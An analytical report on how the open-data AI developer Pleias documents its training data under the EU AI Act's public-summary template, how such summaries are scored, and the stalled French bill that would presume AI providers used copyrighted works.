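The table below shows how much of the Commission's template can be filled in for the 1.2-billion-parameter model using only what Pleias published in its release post, its dataset and the ICLR paper.

| Part of the template | Available from public documents | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Pleias, Paris; released December 2024 | Nothing important |
| Type, size and languages | Text; 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens; token counts for 50 languages | Nothing important |
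| Latest date of collection | Some sources run to 2024 | The month |
| Public datasets from third parties | Names and links, including The Stack and Pile of Law | Which ones pass the 3% mark |
| Licensed and other private data | None, if all the data is open | An explicit statement |
| Crawled data | Over 10 million PDFs, found through OpenAlex | Crawler name and behaviour, dates, largest domains |
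| User data | No mention | An explicit statement |
| Synthetic data | Over 30 billion words | Names of the generating models |
| Processing | Filters for toxic text and personal data | How the downloads handled opt-outs |

Most of the form is easy to complete, but the PDFs complicate it. Pleias fetched them automatically from the servers of publishers, universities and archives, which looks like crawling even though a catalogue supplied the addresses. Pleias has not described the crawl in any of these documents, but many of the records link to the original, so an outsider could count the domains and produce an approximate list.

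Nobody outside the company could do the same for the synthetic text. Pleias wrote that it had used "several fine-tuned larger models" to generate billions of tokens of retrieval exercises, without naming any of them. According to Stasenko, Pleias also built a pipeline to remove harmful passages from old books or rewrite them synthetically. Text that a model has only cleaned does not count as synthetic under the template, but a rewritten passage is hard to describe as cleaned.

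The form is much shorter for other developers who train on Common Corpus, because for them it is a public dataset compiled by a third party and they only need to give its name and a link. They still need a copyright policy, and the Commission does not vouch for the licences. But the shorter form is the best argument for documented open data as a way to comply, because Pleias does the tedious documentation once and every other developer can refer to it.

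### Whether the duties apply to Pleias

The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ training operations. Pleias's total can be estimated with the Commission's formula, which uses parameters and tokens, or from the hardware used. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that.

| Model | Chip-hours | From parameters and tokens | From hardware, at 40% |
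|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 2,944 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 1.2B | 23,040 | 3.6 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3B | 92,160 | Token count not published | 1.3 × 10²³ |

The two smaller models are clearly below the threshold. The largest, which Pleias trained on 192 chips for 20 days, could be above or below it, depending on whether the chips ran at more than about 30% of their peak. All three came out before August 2025, so even if the largest is a general-purpose model under the Act, Pleias has until August 2027 to publish its summary.

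The newer models are far below the threshold. Baguettotron would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach it, which is more than 500 passes over SYNTH, and Monad would need nearly 300 trillion. Pleias has also trained Sillon, a 600-million-parameter model that picks out safety signals in messages from passengers of RATP, the Paris transport operator. Sillon would need about 28 trillion tokens, and its task is probably too narrow for the category.

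None of the models below the threshold seems versatile enough to count as general-purpose anyway. This means Pleias advertised full compliance with duties that did not yet exist and probably don't apply to most of its models.

### From the promise to the published summaries

The European Commission lists Pleias as a signatory to the Code of Practice, alongside far larger companies such as Google and OpenAI. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched the web, model repositories and company compliance pages in January 2026 for public summaries of training content. They found only four, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss Apertus models, the Polish Bielik and the image model Bria 3.2, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Pleias, but it was not in breach, given the sizes and dates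 of its models.

Maynard's later survey of eleven models, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, still had no Pleias entry. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin listed 80 summaries in its *GPAI Training Transparency*, including one for Pleias 1.0 and one covering Baguettotron and Monad. The Lab has graded 64 of them, and the two from Pleias are at the top.

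The grades come from a method by Blankvoort and colleagues, who broke the template into 242 questions, such as whether a contact address is present or whether a description is clear. An evaluator marks each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second person checks the marks. Important answers carry more weight. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension to measure whether rights holders and others could act on the information. The December scores below are from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

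| Summary (transparency / usefulness, out of 100) | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | None found | 97 / 97 |
| Pleias 1.0 | None found | 94 / 97 |
| Apertus | 93 / 97 | 90 / 97 |
| Bria 3.2 | 87 / 95 | 86 / 95 |
| SmolLM3 | 83 / 86 | 81 / 85 |
| Bielik v3 11B | 88 / 71 | 89 / 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | 66 / 47 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Not yet released | 58 / 49 |
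| Phi-4 | 33 / 25 | 32 / 24 |

The Lab gave Pleias 1.0 full marks for the section on synthetic data, which outsiders could not have filled in from the release documents. The section on crawled data scored 88 for transparency and 100 for usefulness. Pleias evidently had or could recover the missing information, and was willing to publish it.

Providers with little to declare have an advantage in this scoring. A company with no user data or private datasets can get full marks for transparency in those sections just by saying so. Bria also scored well, although it trains on commercially licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, one of the three people who devised the scoring method, also co-wrote the best-practice paper with Langlais, and Pleias lists Mozilla as a partner. But the gap between Pleias and the large laboratories is too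 wide to be explained by lenient scoring.

A high grade doesn't prove that a summary is true. Maynard points out that providers fill in the form themselves and that no outside body audits the answers. An open dataset helps most here, because anyone can compare the summary of Pleias 1.0 with the corpus. This check is limited for models trained on synthetic text, because a summary can correctly name the model that generated the text while that model's own sources remain unknown. A reader would then need the generating model's own summary, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find one for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and its lists include none for any Qwen model. Pleias has cited the permissive terms of both families in defence of synthetic data.

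### Compliance as a product

Pleias also sells this work. In his December 2025 slides, Langlais described a mission to solve AI problems for "sensitive industries", including compliance, data quality, efficiency and security. On its 2026 website, Pleias presents Common Corpus as the world's largest "rights-cleared and provenance-based dataset" for language models. A second product, Stratum, turns a client's scattered documents into a single "compliant data asset" and handles personal data before anything leaves the client's secure zone. The company has also released a corpus of more than 10 billion tokens for the telecoms industry.

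"Rights-cleared" overstates what Pleias did. In publishing, clearing rights usually means getting the owner's permission for a particular use, while Pleias mostly read existing labels and applied date rules. A cautious buyer should ask how often the labels are wrong and who pays if a rights holder complains.

It isn't clear to what extent clients pay Pleias for provenance. In its website's headline, Pleias promises a data layer that makes the customer's AI "outperform", and doesn't mention the law. In its showcase for RATP, it stresses that Sillon took three months to develop, beats closed models 200 times its size and runs on infrastructure the operator controls. Pleias trained Sillon through a fully synthetic pipeline, so RATP could learn little from Common Corpus' licence records about where the model's training text came from.

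## The French dispute between AI developers and rights holders

A provider can get full marks for its public summary without telling a novelist whether it trained on her book. French authors and publishers want a law that closes this gap. In April 2026 the Senate, the upper house of the French parliament, passed a bill under which a provider would often have to show that it had not used a protected work. The National Assembly, the lower house, has not voted on it yet. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, is among the companies trying to stop the bill.

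### What each side wants

Rights holders want to know which works an AI provider used, and they want to be paid. The Senate's culture committee summarised their case in *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026). It argues that creative works are the only input AI companies expect to get for free, and that the models' output then competes with those works at a much lower price. Only the provider knows what it copied, so authors can't check whether it respected an opt-out.

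AI developers and rights holders have signed few licences, and almost none outside the press, according to Maurel's report on the bill for the National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026). It cites OpenAI's agreement with the Le Monde group in March 2024 and Mistral's with the news agency AFP in January 2025. In February 2025 five press organisations asked that developers be required to get permission in advance, saying that crawlers regularly ignored their opt-outs. In July 2025 several creators' organisations called the EU's Code of Practice and summary template a betrayal of the AI Act's aims.

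The harm to creators is partly a forecast. One deputy cited a consultancy's estimate that AI threatens 24% of music creators' income by 2028. On the streaming service Deezer, AI-generated tracks already make up about 44% of daily uploads but only 1% to 3% of listening.

Developers want to keep relying on the EU's exception for text and data mining. Mistral's head of public affairs told deputies in January 2026 that the exception allows the company to train its models. Developers fear that the bill would bring lawsuits they could not defend, and that American competitors could bear the cost more easily.

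### From failed talks to a stalled bill

The bill followed two reports from the CSPLA, the culture ministry's advisory council on copyright. The first, in December 2024, covered what the public summary should disclose. The second, in June 2025, covered payment. In it, Alexandra Bensamoun and Joëlle Farchy proposed several ways to help rights holders, including the presumption that became the bill.

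Bensamoun also questioned whether the mining exception covers model training at all. Under international and EU law, a copyright exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm its owner's interests. She asked how copying on such a scale could be a special case, and whether it undercut a licensing market that might otherwise develop.

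On 9 July 2025, the Senate's culture committee adopted a report by Agnès Evren, Laure Darcos and Pierre Ouzoulias that set out a three-step plan. Parliament would first wait for the outcome of the talks that the culture and economy ministries had opened in June between developers and rights holders. If these failed, senators would table a bill creating the presumption. If that failed too, France would tax AI providers' turnover in the country. The talks ended in late November without a shared solution, and the senators tabled their bill on 12 December.

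The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and the National Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged on 2 June. Emmanuel Maurel, who steered it through the committee, opposed every amendment because any change would send the text back to the Senate. He thought the bill could become law before parliament stops work for the 2027 presidential election only if the Assembly passed the same text as the Senate.

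This gave opponents an easy way to block it. In June, deputies filed more than a hundred amendments, and the bill never reached the floor. Most of the amendments came from President Macron's party, Renaissance, according to Electron Libre. Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that LaScam, a society that manages authors' rights, accused the party's leader, Gabriel Attal, of organising the bill's "abandonment".

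The Socialists put the bill on the agenda again for 19 November, a day reserved for their bills. The committee voted for a compromise amendment the day before, Burnod reported, though a changed text would have needed another vote in the Senate. The far-right Rassemblement national then filed a series of further amendments, which Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, described as an attempt to slow the debate. Deputies ran out of time to vote, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). As of early December 2026, the bill is still not law.

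### How the presumption would work

The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) sets out the rule in a single sentence. In a civil case, the court would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if there was an indication that made this use plausible. The indication would have to relate to how the system was developed or deployed, or to what it generates. The provider could then rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

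The author would still have to show that the work is protected and that she holds the rights. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French state on draft laws and is its highest administrative court, says in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) that she would also need a sign, and that one may be enough. The Conseil d'État, the Senate committee and Maurel all give examples of such signs, some much stronger than others.

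| Possible sign | How strongly it points to use of the work |
|---|---|
| The model reproduces long passages | Strongly, unless other texts quote the same passages |
| The provider downloaded a pirate library | Strongly, if the library held the work |
| The provider's public statements, or documents from a foreign lawsuit | Depends on whether they identify the source of the data |
| An expert's analysis of the model or its data supply | Depends on the method |
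| The model writes in the author's style | Weakly, because it could have learned the style from imitators or critics |

The most contentious of these is imitation of a style, which the Senate committee and Maurel both say could trigger the presumption. Jean Bodart, a deputy who supported the bill, objected that a model can pick up a style without processing the author's works. Copyright does not protect style either, as the explanation of one amendment published by the Assemblée nationale notes. That amendment would have let authors ask a provider about the use of their works and treated 60 days of silence as grounds for the presumption. Silence would be a better trigger than style, because it would reward providers who can answer.

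The Conseil d'État found no conflict with the constitution or with EU law, since member states may set their own rules of evidence. It suggested several changes, which the Senate adopted. The original text presumed that a work had been "exploited", a word tied to the right of reproduction, which only EU law can define. The Senate changed the word to "used". It also limited the rule to civil cases, extended it to cases already under way, and applied it explicitly to the providers of both models and systems. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on the liability.

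The Conseil d'État stressed that the court would presume use, not infringement. A provider that fails to disprove use can still rely on the mining exception. The judge would then decide whether the exception applies, whether the provider had lawful access to the work, and whether the author had opted out properly. The bill therefore helps authors prove use but doesn't settle whether that use was legal. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception covers training a chatbot on press articles, and in June Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027. If the Court of Justice rules that it doesn't, French authors who benefit from the presumption will be close to winning; otherwise, many will lose even after establishing use.

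The European Parliament endorsed a similar idea in its non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026. Its presumption would apply when a provider failed to be fully transparent, and would carry all the legal consequences of an infringement. The difference is large for a company like Pleias, because full disclosure would prevent the European presumption from arising, whereas under the French bill even a fully open provider might have to answer a claim based on one suspicious output.

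### The technology sector's objections

Developers argue that they cannot prove a negative. The Journal du Net opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) warns that the bill would require impossible proof, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI. Maurel replies that companies are responsible for knowing what they put into their products. Another deputy, Béatrice Piron, said that a register of training data would be enough to rebut the presumption.

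For new models, Maurel and Piron have the better argument. A provider that keeps its data can search even trillions of tokens for sentences from a particular book. Paraphrases and translations are harder to find, but a good record of sources would narrow the search. Older models are a bigger problem, because the rule would apply to pending cases and nobody can document data that a company has since deleted. The deputy Prisca Thevenot proposed a six-month delay before the law took effect, which would not have solved this.

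Maurel says that lawsuits are expensive for authors and that providers will buy licences to avoid them. But providers will buy licences for that reason only if they think a lawsuit is likely, so the bill depends on the same threat that worries them. Thevenot wanted the presumption to require several serious and consistent signs instead of one. Maurel refused, because authors would then have to prove much of what the presumption was meant to spare them from proving.

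Another amendment, Bothorel's *Amendement N° AC8*, which the committee rejected, would have limited the presumption to works whose owners had opted out. The mining exception also depends on lawful access, so an author whose novel came from a pirate library could have a good claim without having opted out, but the amendment would have denied her the presumption.

*Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that industry groups also warn that some models could become unavailable in France, though they have not named any. Maurel recalls hearing the same prediction about Netflix when the EU discussed making streaming platforms invest in European works, but Netflix stayed.

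Supporters of the bill say they are mainly targeting American and Chinese companies. But the text does not limit the bill to them, and one deputy noted that the publisher Nouveau Monde Éditions accuses Mistral of using more than 200 of its books. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) shows that Mistral and Afnum, a trade body for the digital industry, were still campaigning against the bill in November. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, would prefer a tax, according to the automated news digest Le Fil IA.

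### An author sues two providers

Suppose the bill becomes law and a novelist finds that two chatbots can write a scene very close to one in her 2015 novel. One provider has published its training corpus and the other keeps its corpus secret. She sues both, and the court accepts the scenes as a sign that the providers used her novel.

The open provider can invite the court to search the corpus. If an expert finds neither the novel nor any long extract, that is good evidence, but the provider must also show that it trained the model on this corpus and nothing else. Bodart worried that a provider could hand the judge an incomplete or purged corpus. This is difficult with a dataset that thousands of people downloaded before the lawsuit, but the provider could still have trained on private data as well. Training logs and token counts that match the published files would help rule this out.

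If the expert does find the novel, the author no longer needs the presumption, because the provider has published the proof. If the book was included because it was wrongly labelled CC BY, the provider would have to rely on the mining exception or argue about damages. A company that publishes its data therefore takes a legal risk that competitors avoid by keeping theirs secret, at least until a law like this one makes secrecy risky too.

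A provider that keeps its training data secret can still defend itself by showing its records to a court-appointed expert, under rules that protect trade secrets, without making them public. If it kept no usable records, it will probably fail to rebut the presumption. It could also concede that it used the novel and rely on the mining exception. That might work if it copied the text from a lawful website with no opt-out, but not if it took the book from a pirate library.

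Synthetic data makes the open provider's case much harder. Suppose the provider trained its model on text written by another company's model. The expert searches every published document and does not find the novel, but the other company may have trained on it, and the scene could have passed from one model to the next. The bill doesn't define "use", so a judge would have to decide whether it covers indirect use. If the synthetic corpus contains recognisable passages from the novel, the author has a strong claim however they got there. If it contains only a similar style or plot, the provider can show that it did not copy the novel directly, but it can't rule out that the novel influenced its model through the other company's.

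The provider's own disclosure could even count against it. Its public summary should name the generating model, and if that model's developer is known to have used pirate libraries, the author could present this as a sign relating to development. The Conseil d'État explains how a company that builds on another's model can bring the developer into the case, but does not discuss companies that train on another model's output. This problem would affect Baguettotron and Monad, which Pleias trained on synthetic text, more than Pleias 1.0.

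### Where Pleias stands

Pleias built Common Corpus with support from LANGU:IA, a French government project backed by the culture ministry, and the corpus includes text from Gallica, the digital collection of the French national library. The ministry also ran the failed talks between developers and rights holders, which sought licences that Common Corpus does not need.

Pleias does not seem to have taken a public position on the bill. Neither the Conseil d'État's opinion nor the Senate committee's summary mentions the company, and in the Assembly committee's debate Mistral was the usual example of French AI. Pleias's views on training data don't show whether it would support the bill, since a company can favour open data and still oppose a rule that encourages lawsuits.

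The bill would probably still apply to Pleias. It has no computing threshold, so it would not exempt the company's models for being small, as Article 53 does for most of them. Public-domain works would not be a problem. The deputy Éric Bothorel proposed exempting them explicitly but withdrew his amendment after Maurel replied that copyright does not apply to them. The presumption would cover openly licensed works, which are still under copyright, but Pleias would have no reason to deny using them and would rely on the licence.

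In its summary, the Sénat argues that the bill would favour providers that document their sources and negotiate licences. Pleias documents its sources but has little need to negotiate licences. An amendment by the deputy Maillard would have lifted the presumption for providers that had signed a mining agreement with organisations representing rights holders. A company that uses only open text would have had no reason to sign one, so it would not have received the exemption.

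### Why open data does not settle the question of payment

If every developer used only correctly labelled open text, the complaint about unauthorised copying would mostly disappear, but living authors would earn nothing from AI training. Pleias needs no licence from a novelist whose book is absent from Common Corpus, and a scientist whose article is included has already allowed free reuse. Many of the other writers in the corpus died long ago.

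Training on open data also doesn't stop AI-generated work from competing with human work. A model trained on nineteenth-century French newspapers can still write advertising copy or summarise the news, and a client who uses it may stop hiring a writer. That writer has no copyright claim if the model copied none of her work.

Pleias's central argument is awkward for rights holders as well as developers. The Sénat bases the case for payment partly on the claim that AI models could not exist without creators' works, and Maurel compares a model without human-made data to a car without fuel. If open text is good enough for training, publishers can charge less for their own text, because a developer won't pay more for a licence than the extra quality is worth. The weaker results of models trained on open text therefore help publishers in negotiations. Large developers have a reason to pay for recent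 books and journalism as long as those improve their models.

The sums can be large when a developer has already copied the works. Bodart cited the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, over pirated books, where the figure was about $3,000 per book and $1.5 billion in total. He complained that the French bill contains nothing on how payment should work beyond making lawsuits a credible threat.

On 19 November 2026, the day the AI bill ran out of time, Parliament adopted a law that lets the media regulator Arcom demand data from online platforms and set what they pay news publishers, according to Boero (2026), in *Droits voisins*. The law covers platforms' use of press content and does not create the presumption for AI training.

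The senators' last-resort proposal is a tax on AI providers' French turnover to compensate the cultural sector for its losses. Authors could receive money even from companies that never used their books. Pleias would also have to pay the tax unless lawmakers made an exception for open data.
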